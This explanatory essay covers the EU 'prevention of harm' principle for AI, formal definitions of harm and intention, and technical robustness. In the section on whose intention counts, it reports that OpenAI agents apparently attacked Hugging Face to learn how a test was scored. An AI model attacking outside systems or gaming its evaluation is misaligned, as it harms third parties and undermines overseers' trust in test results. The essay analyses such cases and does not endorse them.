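# The principle of prevention of harm in AI system design: intended and unintended harms

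## What does the principle of prevention of harm require?

Prevention of harm is a principle of AI ethics that requires that AI systems neither harm people nor make existing harm worse. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in 2018, formulated the principle this way in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The principle covers both intended and unintended harm.

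Suppose, as an everyday case of unintended harm, that a driver follows a navigation app home on a winter evening. The app picks a steep back lane because it is four minutes faster. The lane has iced over, the car slides into a wall, and the driver breaks a wrist. The map is correct, the lane is the fastest route, nobody has tampered with the software, and the developers wanted to save people time. The principle still covers this case, because the expert group's wording concerns what happens to people and makes no exception for good motives.

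### The wording of 2019

The core of the principle is that AI systems "should neither cause nor exacerbate harm or otherwise adversely affect human beings", as quoted in Francesca Pratesi and Umberto Straccia's undated handbook entry *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. The word "exacerbate" means that developers cannot excuse a system that worsens a harm by saying the harm already existed. For example, a tenant-screening program that learns from decades of landlords' refusals did not start the exclusion of certain families from decent housing, but it still falls short of the principle if it makes that exclusion worse.

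The group counted collective harm as well as harm to individuals. If the navigation app sends thousands of cars a day through one village, the village as a whole is harmed, even if no single resident could show an injury. The group also included intangible harm to the social, cultural and political environment, which would cover a news feed that makes a town's public debate more hostile. It took protecting people from harm to mean protecting their dignity and their mental and physical integrity. Including dignity extends the principle further, because a benefits office's chatbot that treats every applicant as a suspected fraudster may wrong them without affecting anyone's health or finances.

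The system and its surroundings must also be safe and secure, and the system must be technically robust and should not be open to malicious use. Guarding against malicious use makes designers answerable, to some degree, for harm that other people intend. For example, a location-sharing feature that helps parents find their children can also help a violent man find his former partner. The group also asked that vulnerable people receive greater attention and be included in developing, deploying and using AI systems. It singled out relationships in which one side holds more power or information, such as those between employers and employees or governments and citizens. It also asked for consideration of the natural environment and all living beings.

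Taken literally, the core sentence forbids all harm, and no useful system could comply. A program that reads medical scans, for example, will eventually miss a tumour. The group left some room by framing its principles as imperatives that practitioners should always strive to follow. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, recounts that the group also added a passage on trade-offs after commenters asked what to do when principles conflict. Under that passage, if people can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not go ahead in that form, and some rights, including human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests.

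The effort the principle requires depends on what is at stake. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the policy paper that welcomed the guidelines, contrasts an application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer. The book recommender can be supervised less closely.

### From medical ethics to the draft of 2018

Prevention of harm is one of four principles in the guidelines. The others are respect for human autonomy, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it produced a given result. The four principles overlap a good deal. For example, a shopping assistant that manipulates lonely customers violates their autonomy and may also damage their mental integrity.

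The older name for the principle is non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm. It comes from medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress list it with beneficence (doing good), autonomy and justice in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. A surgeon can fulfil the duty to do no harm without doing the patient any positive good, for example by refusing an operation because it is more likely to injure her than cure her.

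The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) describes how the principle passed from medical ethics to AI. Luciano Floridi and colleagues, in a project called AI4People, surveyed the principles of an earlier Commission advisory group on ethics and 36 principles from other sources. They found that all of these fitted under the four principles of medical ethics, and they added a fifth, explicability, to suit AI. The expert group adopted all five.

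The medical model fits AI imperfectly. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can accept or refuse the risk. In its draft, the group tried to apply this model to AI by calling for informed consent as a means to non-maleficence. But informed consent covers only the people who interact with the system. The residents of the village where the app diverted traffic never installed it, and nobody asked for their consent.

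The group published its draft on 18 December 2018, six months after its first meeting. The draft called the principle "The Principle of Non maleficence: 'Do no Harm'". A six-week public consultation followed and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text, published on 8 April 2019, renamed the principle "prevention of harm" and reduced the number of principles from five to four by dropping beneficence. According to Smuha, the inclusion of beneficence was among the most controversial points the 52 members discussed, and they often did not split along industry and civil society lines. Some of its content survived as a general statement that AI systems should improve individual and collective wellbeing.

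The content of the principle also changed. The group's draft listed physical, psychological, financial and social harm, warned against discriminatory training data and ideological polarisation, and said that harm to the environment "may be considered part of" the principle. The final version includes the environment without the "may". It also moves unequal power, which the draft covered in its opening guidance, into the principle itself. The most important addition for designers is the requirement for technical robustness and protection against malicious use. Neither appears in the draft's account of non-maleficence, where the group dealt with harm to people and left engineering to a separate part of the framework.

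In December the group wrote that, even with good intentions, "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". By April it had simplified the sentence to say that, even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm. The December wording attributes unintended harm to poor engineering, while the April wording also covers the icy lane case, where the engineering was competent but the system did not suit the road. The later version describes the problem better, though it is unclear whether the group intended the difference.

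### Why robustness became the technical partner

The group's larger idea was "trustworthy AI", which in the final guidelines requires three components, none of which is sufficient on its own. An AI system should be lawful, complying with the laws that apply to it. It should be ethical, respecting ethical principles, including prevention of harm. It should also be robust, both technically and socially.

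The draft had only two components: an "ethical purpose" that covered both law and ethics, and technical robustness. Commenters complained that the group had blurred legal duties with voluntary ethical ones, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of ethical promises to avoid binding rules. According to Smuha, the group responded by setting up a small legal task force to review the text and by separating "lawful" from "ethical", so that nobody could mistake compliance with one for compliance with the other.

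Both versions of the guidelines include robustness. The draft treated law and ethics mainly as limits on what people intend to do with AI, but an organisation with a legal and ethical purpose can still release a system that fails in heavy rain. The group included robustness to address such failures. Following the guidelines, Pratesi and Straccia describe it as the basis for confidence that a system with an ethical purpose will not cause unintentional harm.

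Below the principles, the group set seven more concrete requirements. One of these, "technical robustness and safety", covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reliability. The European Commission's web page goes too far in describing this requirement as "the only way" to ensure that people can minimise and prevent unintentional harm too. The navigation app was accurate and reliable, and it would have sent the next driver down the same lane. The Commission is more careful in its policy paper, where it also asks developers to assess the risks of using a system, protect the physical and mental safety of everyone concerned, and make unintended consequences reversible where possible.

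### From guidance to law

Six weeks after the guidelines appeared, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Principle 1.4 is the closest counterpart to prevention of harm. It asks that AI systems stay robust, secure and safe from design to retirement, so that they work properly and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse", or in other adverse conditions. Overlap between the two groups that drafted the documents helps explain the resemblance. Smuha points out that several experts sat on both groups, that the Commission was itself a member of the OECD's, and that the OECD took over the term "trustworthy AI". Forty-two countries adopted the OECD principles in 2019, and the G20 governments supported a version of them that June.

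The OECD's text differs in two substantive ways. It rules out only "unreasonable" risk, which openly allows for some remaining risk, whereas the European text does so only in its passage on trade-offs. It also lists the conditions in which a system must be safe, starting with normal use, so a developer cannot meet Principle 1.4 merely by guarding against breakdowns and attackers. When the OECD revised the Recommendation in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. In a neighbouring principle, it also asked for safeguards against use outside the intended purpose and against intentional or unintentional misuse.

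Neither text is legally binding. The European Commission stated that the guidelines create no new legal obligations, and an OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments promise to do their best to carry out. Critics faulted the expert group for this. Smuha replies that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and that the same group later recommended, in June 2019, that the EU consider mandatory oversight of AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Rules on product liability, data protection and medical devices also applied to AI systems before anyone wrote guidelines for them.

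The European Commission describes its White Paper of February 2020, which set out plans for AI regulation, as "largely inspired" by the group's work. Binding rules specific to AI followed in 2024 with the EU AI Act. Recital 27 of the Act refers to the 2019 guidelines and explains technical robustness and safety partly as minimising unintended harm. Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but recitals impose no duties of their own, and Recital 27 describes the group's principles as non-binding. The Act's duties are in its articles, such as Article 9, which requires the risks of high-risk systems to be managed.

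### The basic terms

Applying the principle to a real system requires a few terms from safety engineering and product law. The navigation app illustrates each one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A setback to a person's or group's health, safety, rights, property or other interests; it may be physical, mental, social or economic | The driver's broken wrist |
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm | The app ranks routes by time alone and takes no account of ice |
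| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | The chance of a crash on the lane, weighed with how bad the injuries would be |
| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider supplies the system, including its context and conditions of use | Guiding people who drive cars on public roads |
| Normal use | Use in keeping with the intended purpose | Following the app home from work, in January as in June |
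| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, may bring about | A lorry driver uses the car app because it is free, and meets a low bridge |

A system can contain a hazard for years without hurting anyone. An app that ranks routes by time, for example, might cause no harm all summer, then send people onto icy roads after the first frost. Developers can look for hazards before release, when there are no harms yet to count.

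The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. If one winter trip in 10,000 down the lane ends in an injury, and drivers make 50,000 such trips, the developers should expect about five injuries. The product is useful for comparing a rare disaster with a common nuisance, but it does not show who gets hurt. Five injuries spread across all drivers count the same as five injuries to elderly people on foot. Since the expert group asked for greater attention to vulnerable people, a single figure for risk is not enough to determine whether a system meets the principle.

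The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, defines the system's intended purpose and could do so in a way that avoids responsibility. For example, it could write "not for use in winter" into the terms of service and deny responsibility for the icy lane. The AI Act makes this harder in two ways. First, it takes the intended purpose from the provider's advertising and sales material as well as from the instructions, so if an app's advertisements show snowy roads, its intended purpose includes driving on them. Second, it defines reasonably foreseeable misuse by what people can be expected to do, whatever the instructions forbid. The provider knows that most drivers will keep using the app in winter, so that use is foreseeable even if the terms exclude it.

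## What counts as harm, and when is it intended?

Whether something harmed a person depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down an icy lane and he breaks his wrist. It is easy to agree that the route harmed him, because he would very probably have got home unhurt on the main road. It is harder to judge a case in which a hospital's software recommends a drug and the patient dies. She may have been dying anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the recommendation.

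Under what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an action harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe this as the most widely accepted definition and turn it into a formula that software can use.

Some philosophers define harm without the comparison, as causing a bad state such as pain, disease, disability or death. But as Richens and colleagues point out, someone who steals half of a lottery winner's jackpot surely harms her, even though owning half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. Other philosophers count any loss of something good as a harm, whatever caused it. This definition doesn't distinguish between deaths caused by a disease and deaths caused by the doctor's drug, which is a serious gap if the aim is to tell designers what they must not cause.

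### Two drugs with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate their formula with a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Half of that 40% recover on their own, so 80% recover in all. Treatment B cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. If the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, 100 patients fare as follows.

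| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who would have recovered untreated | 50 recover | 40 recover, 10 die |
| 50 who would have died untreated | 30 recover, 20 die | 40 recover, 10 die |
| Total | 80 recover, 20 die | 80 recover, 20 die |

Treatment A harms nobody, because all 20 patients who die would have died anyway. Treatment B kills 10 people who would have recovered without it. Software that maximises the recovery rate would rate A and B equally, because the hospital's records for the two drugs look identical. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would not show whether the patients who died would have recovered without treatment.

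To put a number on it, write U for utility, a measure of how well things go for the patient (here 1 for recovery and 0 for death). Then pick a default action to compare with, in this case no treatment. For each patient, subtract the utility under the action taken from the utility under the default, and count the result only if it is positive:

> expected harm = average of max(0, U(default action) − U(action taken))

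This gives 0 for treatment A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for treatment B, the share of patients who would have recovered untreated and are allergic. The "max" stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. Expected benefit, which counts gains instead of losses, is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs, which equals their improvement on the untreated recovery rate of 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

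Their remedy is to charge extra for harm. A harm-averse agent maximises

> expected utility − λ × expected harm

where λ (lambda) is a weight that its designers choose. With λ at zero the agent is indifferent between the drugs, and with any positive λ it picks A. The size of λ matters once the drugs are no longer tied. Suppose that chemists improve B so that it cures 85% and kills 15%. Its expected harm falls to 0.075, and the agent now prefers B if λ is below two thirds and A if it is above. The formula does not supply λ. Somebody has to decide how many extra cures would justify killing a patient who would have lived.

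Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to results from randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the optimum, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. Richens and colleagues did not try the lower doses on patients, but these calculations from a model suggest that avoiding harm need not mean giving up much benefit.

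Being averse to risk is different from being averse to harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return the $80, or make a trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant that penalises uncertainty never makes that trade, however its designers set the penalty, because it treats the market's ups and downs as its own doing and would rather shrink or cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant takes the $10 only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it is still nominally harm-averse but acts recklessly, staking twenty times Alice's money so that a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 one.

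Penalizing deaths after treatment B when training the software works for the patients in the table, but it can fail elsewhere. If the software is used in a region where the disease kills everyone who goes untreated, treatment B harms nobody and saves 80 patients in 100, compared with 60 for A, yet a large enough penalty would still steer doctors to A. Richens and colleagues prove a related, more general result. Under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which an agent pursuing that objective does needless harm, even if engineers retrain it there. "Needless" means that another action was at least as good for the person and less harmful. The theorem does not show that a given product will ever be exposed to such a change.

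### Compared with what?

The figure of 10% depends on the assumption that allergy and natural recovery are unrelated. A trial cannot check this, because no patient is both treated and untreated. If the allergy affected only people who would have died anyway, B would harm nobody, and if it affected only people who would have recovered, B would harm 20%. Treatments A and B had the same trial results, so from those results alone, either could harm anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Doctors can tell that A is harmless only by knowing how it works in the body.

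*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) points out that, in general, outcome data give only upper and lower limits for this kind of harm. It contrasts the measure with "interventionist" harm, which is easier to establish because it does not require knowing how the same person would have fared under both treatments. However, no interventionist measure can distinguish A from B unless doctors can identify the allergic patients in advance.

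A deeper problem is that whether a treatment counts as harmful depends on the default it is compared with. Treatment A harms nobody compared with no treatment. But if the default is treatment B, the hospital's standard drug, A harms 16 patients in 100, because 20 die on A and 16 of those have no allergy and would have lived on B. Richens and colleagues accept this, and hold that a question about harm is incomplete until someone names the comparison. A doctor who gives nothing when guidelines require treatment A harms the patient, but a passer-by who gives nothing does not, because treatment is the default only for the doctor.

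That seems right about doctors and passers-by, but it means that we have to make judgements about duty before we can calculate harm. It also lets each side in a dispute pick the default that suits it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour. The patient dies. His family compares the software's reading with what a human reader would probably have seen. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other results the software might have given.

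Omissions raise the same difficulty. If Alice thinks about giving Bob her golf clubs and then keeps them, Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, but hardly anyone would say that she harmed him; she only failed to benefit him. The comparative account gets this right only if the default is that Alice keeps her clubs. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them.

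Preempted causes are harder to handle, because a sensible default is not enough. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and the rebels would have killed everyone in it. The bombing clearly harmed the refugees, but a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened implies that it did not, because they would have died either way. Puzzles like these led the philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, to call harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and to propose replacing the concept.

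Beckers and colleagues think the idea can be saved. They argue that most of the puzzles are really about causation, and that researchers on causation have already dealt with them. Their definition has two conditions:

- The person ends up below a default utility, meaning a level of wellbeing that serves as the baseline in that situation.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

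A test of the second condition may hold fixed other things that actually happened. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the drone killed them first. If that fact is held fixed and the bombing is removed, the refugees live, so the bombing harmed them. The first condition deals with omissions. A waiter in the United States normally receives a tip, so a customer who leaves none puts him below the default, but in much of Europe a customer who leaves no tip does the waiter no harm.

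A harm is a "strict harm" only if the alternative would not have been even worse. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on the motorway. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured less badly than he would have been in a collision. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car, and the default is 1. The swerve harmed him because he ended up below the default, and he would have been unhurt if we remove the swerve while holding fixed that his car did not hit the stationary one. But if the car had actually done nothing, it would have crashed and his utility would have been 0. The swerve was therefore not a strict harm, and the manufacturer can admit that it harmed Bob and argue that it was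 justified.

Bob disagrees, claiming that with a warning he could have steered around the obstacle unhurt. If "warn Bob" is among the options, the swerve counts as a strict harm. The dispute is therefore about whether a late warning was a real option. The definition does not settle this, and Beckers and colleagues do not want it to. I would add that the manufacturer itself removed that option by limiting the car to two responses.

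Richens and colleagues object that the definition proposed by Beckers and colleagues implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer does not try to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The soldier dies whatever the officer does. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under the definition the officer harmed him. Another objection is that the test requires searching through combinations of actions and circumstances, which quickly becomes unmanageable in practice. Beckers and colleagues concede this, but expect that the models people need for questions of harm will be small.

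Beckers and colleagues object in turn that if the default is whatever the clinical guidelines prescribe, a doctor who follows them and sets off a fatal allergy has done no harm, because she took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the natural comparison there is with no treatment. Each side can therefore save its definition by choosing the right baseline. The formula of Richens and colleagues is probably more useful before release, when designers need averages over many people, and the analysis of Beckers and colleagues after an accident, when the question is what happened to one person.

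When one cause preempts another, Richens and colleagues separate an action's direct harm from its total harm. Suppose a pickpocket takes $1 from Bob and so scares off a rival who would have taken $2. Her direct harm to Bob is $1, and her total harm is zero. They think direct harm matters here. But the same equations describe a markswoman who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture, and there they use total harm, reasoning that she fired to prevent the torture. In such cases, the verdict on harm already depends on what the agent intended.

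### Ends, means and side effects

Suppose a lending app makes much of its money from late fees. If its designers hide the due date so that more customers miss it, the harm is intended, because the missed payments are a means to collecting fees. If they instead move the date into a menu to tidy the screen, customers who miss the same payments lose just as much money, but the missed payments are a side effect.

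Many people think it matters morally whether a harm is intended. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, states when someone may do a thing that has both a good and a bad effect. The act itself must be good or neutral. The person must intend the good effect, and must not intend the bad one either as an end or as a means. The good must outweigh the bad, and on stricter versions the person must also take care to keep the harm small. Hiding the due date fails this test because the harm is the means. Tidying the screen might also fail, even though the harm is unintended, because a cleaner layout is a poor reason for thousands of people to pay late fees.

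Applying the doctrine requires knowing what somebody intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a test, which supposes that an outcome will happen whether or not the person acts. If some alternative would then be at least as good for her as acting, she intended to affect that outcome. The test assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility for them.

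In one of their cases, Louis plants a bomb to murder his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. The bomb is at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, and going to jail is worth −200. If Louis puts the chance of jail at 10%, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him, while doing nothing is worth 0.

Now suppose that Rufus will die anyway. Doing nothing is worth 100 and planting the bomb is still worth 80, so Louis stays at home, which means that he intended to kill Rufus. Suppose instead that only Sibella will die anyway. Planting the bomb is still worth 80 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Louis goes ahead, which means that her death is a side effect, even if he was certain she would die. Few people would judge him less harshly for that. The doctrine of double effect does not excuse him either, since planting a bomb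 to kill someone is not a good or neutral act.

The simple test needs two refinements. If Louis values each death at 50, he would plant the bomb even if one of the two people were going to die anyway, so the test finds that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together remove his reason to act, and count everything in that set as something he intended to affect. They also distinguish intending to affect an outcome from intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death, because she preferred another result that she thought possible.

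The test has a weakness that matters for products, which is that its result depends on how the model divides events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a loop of track, where it hits a man whose body stops it. If the model treats "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" as separate items, the person intended the hit but not the death, whereas if it treats them as a single item, the person intended the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single item when the person cannot imagine one without the other.

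A social media company could exploit the same freedom by saying that it aims to increase minutes of use and that compulsive use is a side effect. A fair answer, based on their suggestion, is that compulsion was the means if the designers knew no other way to get the extra minutes.

### Foreseen and unforeseen side effects

If nobody at the navigation company had thought about ice before the first frost, the first broken wrist was an unforeseen side effect. If the company then receives a dozen accident reports and leaves the app as it is, the next broken wrist is a foreseen side effect. It is still unintended harm, because nobody aims at it, but most people would judge the company more harshly. English criminal law draws a similar line between intention and recklessness, which involves foresight without a wish to bring about the result.

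Failing to foresee a harm is not always an excuse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe for his patient because he was too lazy to read the warning about her heart condition. They would judge him by the probabilities he should have had, not the ones he had. Their measure of blame is how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was costly. Suppose a cheap temperature check would have prevented nine in ten of the injuries on the icy lane. The company is to blame for nearly all of those preventable injuries, even if nobody there thought of ice.

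Foresight also comes in degrees. A hospital that prescribes treatment B knows that about 10 patients in 100 will die who would otherwise have recovered, but it does not know which ones. Providers of AI systems are often in this position. A company that has measured its scan reader's error rate foresees roughly how many tumours the reader will miss, so it would be odd to call the resulting deaths unforeseen just because the company does not know which patients will be affected.

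When many parties contribute to a harm, each one's blame can also be low. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, fishermen together deplete a fishery. Each reasonably expects the others to overfish, so his own restraint would change little and his individual blame is low. Yet as a group they could have prevented the collapse, and the group's blame is close to the maximum. The companies behind five navigation apps that each send some traffic through the same village could argue as each fisherman does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

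### Whose intention counts?

The builders and users of an AI system may want different things. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) considers the intentions of both. It compares a system built for harmful purposes to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a user can turn into a weapon or accidentally drop on someone's foot. Because users' intentions are hard to discern and can change, the paper suggests also considering what a user is able to do.

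They put "inappropriate deployments" in a separate category, for cases where someone releases an immature system or people misunderstand how a system behaves, but nobody abuses it. This harm is unintended, and much of it results from poor checking of what the system can and cannot do. Deployers can also have bad intentions. For example, an employer might buy ordinary scheduling software and use it to give impossible shifts to workers it wants to drive out.

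The same harm can be intended by one person and a side effect for another, so calling a harm "intended" is not very informative without saying who intended it. When a violent man uses a location-sharing feature to find his former partner, he intends the harm. For the provider, the harm is a side effect, and a foreseen one if anyone there had considered such misuse.

Some researchers would add the system itself to the list. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test needs only a set of options, some probabilities and a utility function, so in principle engineers can apply it to software that plans. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) is about intention and instrumental goals, which are steps towards other goals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the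 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents attacked the platform to understand how a test was scored. If so, the attack was a means to an end that no person had chosen.

The Decoder reports that METR has also urged AI companies to investigate what "motives" drive serious misbehaviour and how training produced them. Thinking in terms of motives can help engineers predict what a system will do next without deciding whether it has a mind. If a failed sensor causes harm, replacing it may be enough, but if the harm is a step towards the system's goal, the system may find another way to reach that goal when engineers block the first. Harm that only a system "aims" at still counts as unintended for the purposes of responsibility, because no person aims at it, and the people who built and deployed the system must still answer for it.

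| Case | Who intended the harm? | Who foresaw it? |
|---|---|---|
| The first crash on the icy lane | Nobody | Nobody, though the provider could have |
| A crash there after a dozen accident reports | Nobody | The provider |
| A hospital prescribes treatment B | Nobody | The hospital, as a rate and not for any one patient |
| A lending app hides the due date to collect late fees | The provider | The provider |
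| An employer uses scheduling software to drive workers out | The deployer | The deployer |
| A man tracks his former partner through location sharing | The user | The user, and the provider if it had considered such misuse |
| A planning system damages another company's computers to reach its goal | No person; on some accounts, the system | Perhaps nobody, or a provider that had seen similar behaviour in tests |

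## How does technical robustness put the principle into practice?

Engineers can test whether a system behaves as intended. PANELFIT, a guide to data protection and ethics in technology, quotes the High-Level Expert Group on AI as saying that technically robust systems should "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm". The group wanted this to hold even when a system's surroundings change, or when people or other software try to disrupt it.

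The group split the requirement into four components: resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. For each component, it wrote questions for design teams to answer about their own systems, and it published a pilot version of the list with the April 2019 guidelines. The group warned that a completed list is not evidence of legal compliance, and it expected teams to adapt the questions to each use.

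### Resilience to attack and security

An attacker can make a harmless system harmful. In data poisoning, an attacker slips false records into the training data, which may teach a fraud detector to ignore the attacker's own transactions. An attacker who can only send inputs can look for a small change that produces a wrong answer, such as a few stickers on a stop sign.

The assessment list includes questions about which attacks the system might be open to, what the team has done to protect it, and how the system behaves in unexpected situations. It also covers whether the system could also be used for harm and, if so, whether the team has taken precautions, which may include not releasing it. To address these questions, an engineer works out who might attack the system and what they could reach, restricts access to the training data, and then tests the system by attacking it.

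To measure the result, write f(x) for the system's output on an input x, y for the correct output, and L for the loss, a number that says how bad an output is. Developers normally train a system to make the loss small on average over P, the data they expect it to meet:

> average loss = average over (x, y) from P of L(f(x), y)

An attacker does not send average inputs. Adversarial robustness is therefore measured by the worst loss he can cause by changing each input slightly:

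> adversarial loss = average over (x, y) from P of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ (delta) is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the engineer allows for. In adversarial training, the developers search for a damaging change to each training example and train the system on the altered version. This often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Conversely, *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

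A guide for companies from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) describes a simpler test, using the example of a system that flags false complaints. The system's worst error is to label a genuine complaint false, because nobody then deals with it properly. The testers pick equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly change 5% of the words in each, and measure how much the system's output varies.

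Testing with random changes can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system classifies 95 of 100 complaints correctly, and an engineer tries 20 rewordings of each complaint. For 15 of those 95, exactly one rewording produces a wrong answer, and the five complaints it originally got wrong stay wrong in every rewording. The error rate over all 2,000 rewordings is 5.75%, barely above the original 5%. But an attacker who finds the worst rewording of each complaint raises the error rate to 20%. AESIA's test therefore checks resistance to typing mistakes well but resistance to attackers poorly.

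Both kinds of test also provide little evidence about inputs unlike the ones tested. AESIA gives the example of an image classifier that still recognises a car after the picture has been rotated by 5 degrees. That result is "local", meaning that it holds for that picture but may not hold for others. AESIA advises making local tests as extensive as possible.

Resistance to attack does not cover all malicious use. A man can track his former partner through a location-sharing feature without sending deceptive inputs or breaking security, because the feature works as its developers built it. Of the questions about attack, only the one about a harmful second use would lead the team to consider this case.

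### Fallback plan and general safety

No system can handle every situation, so the group also asked for a plan for when a system cannot continue safely. In the relevant questions, which *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reprints, the group suggested switching to another technical procedure or asking a human operator before going on. It also asked about the thresholds that trigger the plan, whether the team has tested it, and what would happen if the system gave wrong results or became unavailable. Other questions concern third parties, the environment, animals, and insurance.

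Engineers reduce the risk of harm by setting limits on where the system may operate, adding checks that detect when it has left them, and choosing a safe state for it to enter. The safe state depends on the product. A lift can stop between floors until help arrives, but an insulin pump that stops can put its user in danger within hours.

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback plan can do harm. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but also hit her and stopped with her underneath.

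Then it moved off again, because its software had misread the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at more than 7 miles per hour, before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that the software had failed to locate her, although her legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

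Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape, because a car that stops in a live lane can cause a second crash, and San Francisco's fire department had complained about driverless cars blocking its crews. But the fallback plan depended on the software's assessment of what had happened, which is most likely to be wrong in a crash. Staying put after a minor scrape blocks a lane for a while, but moving with a person under the car can kill them, so staying still is the better default when the software can't reliably identify what the car has hit.

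California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The update made the cars stay where they were after a crash of this kind. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such crash every three and a half months to three years.

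The assessment list includes a question about whether the team has defined and tested its fallback plans. Cruise had defined one, but a test would have revealed the problem only if it had included a dummy under the car.

### Accuracy

Accuracy guards against harm from wrong outputs, such as a missed tumour or a refused benefit. The questions on the list cover what level and definition of accuracy the use requires, whether the data are complete and up to date, what harm wrong predictions would cause, and how the team would notice if there were too many.

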